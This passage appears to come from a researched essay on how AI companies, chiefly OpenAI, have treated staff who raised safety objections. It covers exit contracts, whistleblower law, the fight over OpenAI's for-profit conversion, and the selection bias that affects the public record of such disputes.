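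Altman's signature is on the Aestas agreement of April 10, 2023. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, also signed documents with such provisions, and that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's statement.

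Altman's signature proves that he approved the Aestas agreement, but not that he had read the release clause on page 51. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. But the clause was unusual, and if Altman knew that people leaving were promising never to criticize the company, he had reason to ask what they were getting in return. His denial could be true but is not very convincing. It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know, because he signed a separation letter that stated plainly that people had to sign a release to keep their units. Kwon did say that the delay in catching the problem was "on me."

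### Releasing former staff

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, except those whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Those people were probably senior enough to negotiate their own terms, so the exception may have covered some of the best-informed critics.

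The release did not remove OpenAI's control over share sales. The company told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. It also said it didn't expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise that it wouldn't.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, cites a count from the online forum LessWrong of more than 500 former employees bound by OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and only five publicly confirmed as released. Few people announce their release, so the second number is a poor guide to how many were freed. But the names can matter more than the total. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of who had signed, notes that Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, reported being released. Until then, a leader of one of the main organizations that test OpenAI's models had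 been bound not to criticize the company.

OpenAI accommodated its critics almost completely and within a week, but only after the press had published the terms of its exit contracts. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

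### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive government rewards for useful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

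This charge is more serious than the one about criticism, because a company may lawfully restrict much of what its staff say in public but not what they report to the SEC. A company violates the commission's Rule 21F-17 by imposing an agreement that restricts such reports, even if the agreement never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Whether the whistleblowers were right depends largely on the wording of the OpenAI agreements.

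### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers they feared were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

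1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Companies will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Companies will let staff voice concerns about risks to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
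4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. Six of the eleven signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and signed by name. Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

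The signers made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that their contracts may be why. Kokotajlo's one concrete claim in the accompanying New York Times story was about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, supported the letter's aim but called the fourth principle "obviously crazy." He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would respond by keeping them out of sensitive meetings. The signers had partly anticipated this, since they accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Where none existed, they wrote, employees should be free to go to the public, and in 2024 most AI companies had no such process. Achiam's worry about trust was reasonable, but a company could remove much of the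 risk by setting one up.

Google declined to comment on the letter. OpenAI welcomed debate in general terms and had already started to meet the first principle. Its whistleblower hotline, set up that March, partly met the second, but it did not connect callers to an independent organization. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. It has not adopted the fourth principle, and its dismissals of October 2026 suggest it won't.

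The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* that only OpenAI, of the seven companies assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. A panel of experts graded the companies on 33 indicators, and the highest overall grades were Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C. These grades also covered subjects such as safety research and risk assessment, so they don't specifically measure how well a company treats people who report problems.

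### What the law protects

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* classifies disclosures by whether an employee warns the employer, a government body, or anyone else outside the company. Most US whistleblower laws deal with disclosures to employers and government bodies and protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's law is an exception.

California went further with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees for warning of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting violations of the act itself. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who have authority over them or can investigate. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously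 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. These requirements improve on the reporting address that Shane Jones described at Microsoft.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on older laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. The threshold also excludes most of the disputes described so far, since nobody could plausibly have claimed that Copilot Designer's sexualized pictures or ChatGPT's adult mode would kill 50 people.

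Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, called the Great American AI Act, included its own version of them. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

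Sayidali and colleagues support these bills but want Congress to fix three weaknesses. Koch runs AIWI, so they write as advocates, though their points are specific enough to check. The bills would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not penalize a company for imposing it, and people often obey agreements that no court would enforce. The bills also would not protect unpaid outside testers, whose access a company can cut off. Finally, they don't explicitly list canceling equity as retaliation, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's old threat was illegal. Banning only cancellation would still let companies exclude critics from share sales.

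The European Union relies on its 2019 whistleblower directive, which was due to cover violations of the EU's AI Act from August 2, 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom |
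|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected illegal conduct | Government, or within the company |
| SB 53 | Staff who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of the act | Government, or within the company |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Paid staff | Substantial and specific danger, or illegal conduct | Government, or within the company |
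| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers | Violations of the AI Act and other EU law | Government, within the company, or in some cases the public |

### Telling a private safety group

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote about OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals in a post that Nolan quotes. He said the law generally protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organizations. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgment because he didn't know what the researchers had shared.

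Bullock also thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and there are good reasons for that view. Anyone can found a safety group, and such a group can't order a company to do anything, whereas a regulator can and has a legal duty to handle secrets carefully.

A regulator may not understand the reports it receives, whereas groups such as METR and Redwood Research have people who can read the records of an AI incident. "A Right to Warn" called for a channel to an independent organization with relevant expertise, and lawmakers could create one by approving a short list of evaluators and setting security standards for them. An employee could then show an approved evaluator evidence of a danger without relying on the company's view of what counts as a leak.

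The EU's whistleblower directive would not clearly fill the gap either. It defines a public disclosure as putting information into the public domain, which a private message to a researcher does not do. An employee with legal grounds to tell a newspaper about an imminent danger might therefore have no protection for privately asking an expert whether the danger was real.

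## Former employees against OpenAI's for-profit conversion

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their objections to OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control of its business. Six days later, ten former employees, including five of those twelve, joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. All 17 had left the company, so these were not strictly internal safety objections, though the signatories also sent the letter to OpenAI's board. Many of them probably could not have spoken so freely before May 2024, when OpenAI released most former staff from its non-disparagement clause.

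### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations, according to *An Open Letter* (2025), Not For Private Gain's appeal to the attorneys general. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which would also govern any AGI the company built. The subsidiary's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and the charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In May 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that these safeguards would keep OpenAI focused on its mission.

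In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the whole business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

### The argument for keeping control

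Suppose OpenAI's testers found a dangerous fault in a new model, and fixing it would take six months and cost investors billions. Under the old structure, the directors' legal duty was to the mission, and an attorney general could take action if they neglected it. Under the December plan, the directors would have to weigh the investors' losses against the mission, and only shareholders could sue if they got the balance wrong. In a follow-up letter in May, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware PBC's public mission, more than a decade after the state created the form.

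The former employees saw OpenAI's corporate structure as a safety matter. NBC DFW quotes Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020: "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed." Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser who helped lead the campaign, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by MarketBeat, that the worry was ultimately "who owns and controls this technology once it's created."

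The open letter's argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to serve it.
2. Profit will sometimes conflict with that purpose.
3. Nonprofit control lets the purpose win, because directors owe it a duty that attorneys general can enforce.
4. The plan would end that control, and no payment to the nonprofit could make up for the loss.
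5. OpenAI's stated reasons are mostly about competing with other companies, which does not justify giving up the safeguard.

OpenAI's documents support the claims about its purpose and about conflicts with profit. Its charter provides for such a conflict by promising that OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project and assist it instead. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that the twelve former employees who wrote to the court also relied on this promise, and argued that shareholders would give the company reasons to race.

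The claim that nonprofit control lets OpenAI put its mission first is harder to defend. The nonprofit had full control when the superalignment team ran short of computing power and when OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. The directors used their power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but had to reinstate him within five days. The signers admitted that the safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove those same safeguards, and asked for a board with its own staff, budget and expertise. But a duty gives an attorney general grounds to intervene even if directors seldom act on it, and this mattered more in 2025 than anything the board did by itself.

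The signers said that selling control of OpenAI would be like a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison is persuasive if the charity would have used its control, but if its directors would have approved whatever the managers proposed, the money might have done more good.

The letter also overstates one part of OpenAI's record by treating the 20% computing pledge as broken when the company still had more than two years to fulfill it.

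### What leaders had told recruits

Unlike the law professors and Nobel laureates who signed the open letter, the former employees could also describe what leaders had said inside the company. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), they wrote in their brief that leaders had told recruits and staff that nonprofit control was "critical". All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* adds that Altman reportedly called it "paramount" at an all-staff meeting in late 2020. Dario Amodei left OpenAI that December, so staff may have been looking for reassurance.

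This is very likely true, because OpenAI's leaders said the same thing publicly. In 2017 Altman said that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. In 2019 the company announced that every employee and investor signed an agreement putting the charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

It is less clear what OpenAI owed the people who joined on that basis. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who filed the brief, wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders," NBC San Diego reports. If OpenAI can name what changed, it could fairly answer that it meant what it said in 2020 but circumstances had changed. The open letter asked why the safeguards Altman praised in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024.

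One of the twelve, Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration and called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). His complaint was about the exit agreements, so it bears on whether staff could trust Altman's assurances but not on which corporate structure was safer.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief. She was ruling on legal questions at that stage, and she wrote that the brief made factual assertions that did not help her with them. One of the former employees, Rosie Campbell, testified at the trial a year later.

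### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed more money than investors would put into such an unusual company. It had just closed a $40 billion funding round, the largest ever by a private technology company. In a court filing that the open letter quotes, OpenAI said recent investors had insisted on exit rights if it failed to simplify its capital structure, including the right to get their money back with interest. It also said every major competitor could offer staff and investors ordinary shares.

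When the twelve former employees filed their brief, OpenAI replied that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic and xAI. The comparison is accurate about legal form but omits that OpenAI spent years raising donations as a charity. The signers of the open letter answered that OpenAI's structure was supposed to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI also promised that the conversion would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The signers replied that the nonprofit already had a valuable claim on the company's profits and would only exchange it for shares. In their view, OpenAI had not put a price on the control the nonprofit would give up.

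OpenAI attributed much of the opposition to Elon Musk, who cofounded it and now runs xAI. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accused him of harassing it with legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. Musk did stand to gain from any delay at OpenAI, which is a good reason to be skeptical of his motives but not to dismiss the former employees. Those who still held OpenAI shares would probably have made money if the profit cap were removed, so they were arguing against their own financial interests.

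Later events weakened the argument that OpenAI had to end nonprofit control to raise capital. After OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, Altman said the compromise satisfied investors "well enough" for them to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. In March 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, Tom's Hardware reports. Investors didn't need nonprofit control to end, though they may well have needed the profit cap removed. The signers had made this distinction in April 2025, when they complained that OpenAI had never explained why simpler finances required an end to nonprofit control. The evidence is imperfect, since the nonprofit's remaining control was weaker than before.

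### The reversal and the restructuring

On May 5, 2025, 18 days after the date on the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. Hedley and colleagues disagreed. In a follow-up letter a week later, they said a controlling shareholder can usually do little more than elect and remove directors, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit had been managing the business. They asked for a duty to the mission in the PBC's founding certificate, and for either the power to fire its directors and executives or an equally strong means of enforcement.

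OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, after accepting 20 conditions from the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier plans, and the table compares it with the main requests in the April letter.

| Request | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors put the mission above profit and winning the race | No | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no | Partly |
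| Attorneys general can enforce that duty | No | They can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the 20 conditions | Mostly |
| Investors' returns stay capped | Reportedly no | No cap; the nonprofit gets 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop and assist a safer project | Not mentioned | The PBC adopts the charter, but its certificate does not include the promise | Partly |
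| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | No | No |
| Most directors are independent | Not required | Required, but the PBC's board judges who is independent | Mostly |
| The nonprofit's board has its own staff and budget | Not mentioned | Access to the PBC's employees and support, with no stated budget | Partly |

The former employees got much of what they wanted on safety. *Not For Private Gain* called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The mission comes first when directors decide whether to release a model but not when they decide what to lobby for, even though lobbying could affect safety just as much.

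The result also depends heavily on a small group of people. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, where directors have a different duty on everything except safety and security. The conditions required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who wasn't on the PBC's board. Shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

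The new financial terms were probably better for the nonprofit than the old ones if OpenAI does fairly well, and worse if it does spectacularly well. Reports put the nonprofit's old stake at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. As a simplification, let K be the total return at which all the caps are reached, and V the company's eventual total return, with V larger than K. The old terms would give the nonprofit 0.02K + (V − K), and the new ones give it 0.26V, leaving out the warrant. Once V exceeds about 1.32K, the old terms would give the nonprofit more, because it would receive all of each further dollar instead of 26 cents. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders can't say how likely this is, but the caps existed because AGI might produce enormous profits.

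The warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Hedley and colleagues worried that this condition gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed and might influence the committee that decides whether to halt a release.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case went ahead despite the reversal. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit for suing was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder,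 2026).

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to the Miami Herald.

The verdict therefore neither supports nor undermines the former employees' argument that giving up nonprofit control would exceed the directors' legal powers. OpenAI dropped its plan to give up that control before any court ruled on it, and the attorneys general settled the revised plan by agreement.

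### Who brought about the change

The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for OpenAI's reversal in May. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before the brief, and she and Rob Bonta of California could have gone to court to stop the conversion. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to their "engagement and prompting." Fortune (2025) reports that Altman and Taylor also credited discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders. Altman apparently also told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with it, a denial that another Fortune article (2025) treats with open sarcasm. OpenAI had an obvious motive to deny Musk a victory, and elected officials have a motive to claim success. But both sides of the negotiation agree about what moved the company, and their account is consistent with the attorneys general's power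 to block the deal.

The former employees probably influenced the details more than the main decision. The October terms closely resemble their requests. The mission duty is in the PBC's certificate, at least for safety, and the nonprofit can fire directors, a power that press reports in early May had described as undecided. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called the adoption of the charter one of the key concessions, and the April letter had included the charter's central promise by name among its requests. But Jennings says her office had concentrated on the safety mission and nonprofit control since OpenAI first announced the deal, and it hired its own lawyers and financial advisers, who could have found the same weaknesses in the same documents. Drafts of the conditions from before and after April 17 would show how much the letter changed them.

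OpenAI's leaders partly accommodated the objection, mainly because regulators had taken up the same objection. OpenAI's statements don't specify whether "civic leaders" includes any of the letter's signers.

The former employees no longer risked their jobs by naming Altman in public, but they had to rely on announcements and press reports. Several entries in their comparison of the old and new structures read "unknown" or "rumored." Neither they nor current staff had a vote on the plan, but current staff could threaten to resign, a threat that had helped bring Altman back in 2023. No current employee signed the brief or the letter.

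## How far the public record can be trusted as a sample

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many safety objections their staff raise in a year, or how many their leaders accept. Outsiders know only how leaders responded in the disputes that became public. The mix of responses across all disputes may be very different, so the public cases aren't enough to establish how often leaders overrule or dismiss objectors. Collecting more public cases does little to correct this selection bias, because each new one became public for the same sorts of reasons as the others.

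### What makes a dispute public

The public record makes leaders look less responsive than they are, because the objections they accommodate usually go unreported. If a tester asks for another week and a manager agrees, neither has any reason to call a reporter. The company would also gain little by announcing that its original plan was unsafe.

Dismissed employees have much more reason to speak, because they may want to defend their reputations or bring a lawsuit, and they no longer have a job to protect. This makes removals look more common than they are. Exit contracts have the opposite effect. Until May 2024, OpenAI's probably kept some former staff from describing how they left.

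Most employees whose objections are overridden still have their jobs and could lose them by talking. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of anonymous disclosures, includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, emails and documents. According to the report, the team gave it news articles containing leaks to find out which employees had seen the leaked information. Staff who know about such a tool will probably leak less, which makes overrides look rarer than they are.

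Companies also publicize their own restraint. When David Robinson quit, days after OpenAI had confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company replied that it holds back models when it needs to. Such publicity makes accommodations look more common, but the ones it adds to the public record tend to be large and flattering. Withholding a powerful model makes a company look responsible, so it has more reason to disclose that than to admit that a junior tester caught a serious mistake the day before launch, which would make it look careless.

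Reporters have far better sources at some companies than at others. Of the 16 anonymous safety cases that AIWI lists between March 2025 and February 2026, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None concerns Google DeepMind or a Chinese developer. Some of the 16 have little to do with staff objections (one is about delays in building data centers), so the list mostly shows where journalists have sources. Their access at Anthropic may be improving. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen sources.

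Outsiders have a much harder time learning what happens inside Chinese developers. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their whistleblowing policies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Chinese developer Z.ai chose not to answer. The lack of reported disputes at such a company could mean that its staff are content, that they are afraid to speak up, or that they don't know any reporters.

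### An invented example

Suppose AI companies have 100 internal safety disputes. Leaders accommodate the objection in 60, override it in 30 and remove the objector in the other 10. Suppose also that 2% of the accommodations, 20% of the overrides and 70% of the removals become public.

| Response | All disputes | Chance of becoming public | Public cases | Share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
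| Accommodation | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 8% |
| Override | 30 | 20% | 6 | 42% |
| Removal | 10 | 70% | 7 | 49% |

Leaders remove one in ten objectors and accommodate most. Someone who took the roughly 14 publicly known cases as typical would conclude that leaders remove about half of all objectors and accommodate one in 12.

If exit contracts cut the publicity rate for removals from 70% to 7%, the public would see only 0.7 removals among about eight cases, or 9%, which is close to the true figure of 10%. But overrides would make up 76% of the visible cases, compared with a true share of 30%, so the sample as a whole would still be badly wrong. The companies would also look less punitive than before, even though they had treated their staff no better and had silenced some of them.

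Company announcements would also change the mix of cases the public sees. If companies announced 20% of their accommodations, and the share of removals that became public returned to 70%, 12 of the 25 visible cases would be accommodations (48%) and 7 would be removals (28%).

Only the relative publicity rates affect the mix. If reporters had a tenth as many sources at a second company with identical disputes, all three rates might fall to a tenth there. The mix would look the same, but the public would see one or two cases instead of 14, and the first company would seem to have about ten times as many disputes. Uneven access to sources therefore mostly distorts comparisons between companies.

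In principle, one could correct for this by dividing the number of visible cases of each kind by its publicity rate. Dividing the 1.2 visible accommodations by 2% gives the true figure of 60. But wrongly assuming a rate of 1% would give 120, and 4% would give 30. Nobody knows the real rate for accommodations to within a factor of two, or probably even a factor of ten.

### What the cases can still establish

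The published disputes can't show whether AI companies usually overrule their safety staff or usually listen to them. They also can't easily show that OpenAI treats objectors worse than Google DeepMind does. Trends are doubtful too, because the increase in reported disputes in 2026 may be partly due to more journalists looking for them.

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, and often to show how. OpenAI's own account of the ChatGPT update that flattered users proves that the company launched a model despite its testers' unease, and explains why their concerns did not stop the launch. This would be true however often OpenAI had deferred to its testers before.

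Public disputes are also nearly the right sample for studying what leaders do once an objection becomes public. Microsoft blocked some of Shane Jones's prompts within two days of the press coverage, and OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week. Publicity can probably get leaders to act quickly. But a complaint that makes the news and changes nothing probably gets fewer follow-up stories, so publicity may work less often than it seems to.

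A success rate calculated from AIWI's six case studies of named whistleblowers, who came from AI companies and other technology companies, would be misleading. All six people tried internal channels first, and AIWI found that some change at the company followed in every case. But AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases before choosing the 22 named and anonymous cases it published, and people whose complaints achieved nothing are less likely to be known at all.

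Studying more industries doesn't remove the sampling problem either. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to learn what motivates whistleblowers and how the process unfolds. The cases suit that purpose, but they can't show how many people saw similar wrongdoing and kept quiet.

### What happens to people who report fraud

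Research on corporate fraud comes closer to measuring what outsiders miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. An earlier version (2007) credited employees with 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. No group exposed more cases than employees, but about four in five frauds came out in some other way.

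In 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered, according to a passage that the consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes from the study.

The 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, which a CFA Institute article summarizes, found a much lower rate than 82% among ordinary US workers. It asked about wrongdoing of any kind, and 22% of those who had reported some said they had experienced retaliation. Selection would produce such a gap if the reports that end badly are the ones that become famous. But some of the gap must come from the difference in stakes, because exposing a huge fraud threatens executives far more than reporting a colleague's false expenses.

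Even a perfect count of disputes would leave out workers who never raised their objections. For every 100 workers in the same survey, 45 had observed wrongdoing, and about 29 of them had reported it. Six of those 29 said they had suffered retaliation. Of the 16 who stayed silent, about seven cited fear of retaliation, roughly as many as said they had suffered it.

For AI companies, these studies are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. Like the fraud whistleblowers, safety objectors at large AI companies can give warnings that threaten a product worth billions. But fraud is a crime, while people who object to a launch are usually disagreeing with a lawful decision.

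### An estimate of undetected fraud

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) later estimated how much fraud stays hidden. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought all its former clients extra scrutiny that exposed frauds already under way. If those clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any difference between the two groups in the rate of exposed fraud comes from the scrutiny.

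Suppose ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at 3 of every 100 companies, while the extra scrutiny exposes it at 9 of every 100 similar ones. If the extra scrutiny catches every fraud, a third of frauds normally come to light. If it misses some, the normal share is lower. The method therefore gives a minimum for the share of frauds that stays hidden, which in this example is two-thirds.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that about one-third of frauds come to light in normal times. This implies that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

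Internal safety disputes probably surface less often than fraud does. Auditors, regulators and investors all look for fraud, and investors can sue over it, but few outsiders have the duty or the means to look for cases where a company overruled a tester. The one-third figure for fraud can't simply be applied to safety disputes, because nobody has defined them as precisely as the law defines securities fraud.

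The method might carry over better than the number. It requires an event that opens a company's files for reasons unrelated to how the company treated its staff. Elon Musk's lawsuit came close, since it produced emails and sworn testimony about OpenAI that would otherwise have stayed private. But Musk's lawyers were looking for material that helped his case, and no comparable event has opened the files of every leading developer.

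### Two million internal reports

Complaints that stay inside a company are the largest hidden category. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports, obtained from a company that runs reporting systems for more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Each firm had an average of somewhat under 2,000 reports over the period studied. By comparison, the public knows of perhaps a few dozen safety disputes across all AI companies.

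Firms with more internal reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, according to the anti-corruption center U4's summary of the research. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch explain that a high number of reports can mean that managers are trying to hear about problems early, not necessarily that the firm has more problems. NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, says in an article on the research that some executives aim for zero reports, which they can easily achieve by not telling employees that the system exists.

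OpenAI's prominence in the public record does not prove that it is the worst offender. A company where hundreds of people feel able to sign a critical letter may produce more visible disputes than one where nobody dares. The link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits is a correlation, though, and well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. The reports also covered matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, whereas research staff who think a model needs more testing will mostly say so in a meeting without filing a report.

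### Engineers whose disputes never made the news

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected the kind of disputes that reporters seldom hear about. In the summer of 2022, they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

The interviews include nearly every kind of response found in the public AI disputes. When one engineer reported a problem with safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees' locations. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings but rejected a technical fix as too much work. On a different project, the engineer who reported the crane problem warned that rounding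 map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client did not care, and the manager threatened to fire the engineer, who then quit.

A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying faces would lead to surveillance, and persuaded managers to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The researcher argued that the team was too small for the original project, so this accommodation would be hard to find even in the company's files, where the minutes would show a decision about staffing.

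Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, programming forums and a meetup, and they warn that their results can't show how common any concern is. Only one interviewee worked at a large technology company at the time. The study therefore shows that quiet accommodations, overrides and threats happen, but not how often they happen at OpenAI or Google.

Engineers found it easier to get a bug fixed than to change a goal the organization was committed to. If the same is true of AI companies, leaders may accept most small corrections and refuse most large ones. Public disputes tend to be about large matters, so they would then understate how often leaders listen but give a fair idea of how they respond when a launch or a strategy is at risk.

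### Complaints that only the company can reveal

Known accommodations can also make a company look better than it is. In *No Simple Fix*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) began with 577 incidents from a public database of AI failures and kept the 71 in which an employer's or platform's AI had harmed its own workers. They counted an incident as fixed if the employer repaired the system, stopped using it or paid compensation, and counted unclear cases as unfixed. They found that 26% had been fixed.

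Nedzhvetskaya and Tan doubt that internal complaints work as well as their cases suggest. In two groups of cases, seven incidents in all, workers had complained only inside the company, and the employer resolved every one. But a company has reason to reveal an internal complaint that it resolved, to show that it handles problems well. If it ignores the complaint, the workers may go to a reporter or a court, and the case then counts as a media or legal one. In three other cases, employers had ignored internal reports until workers took the story to the press.

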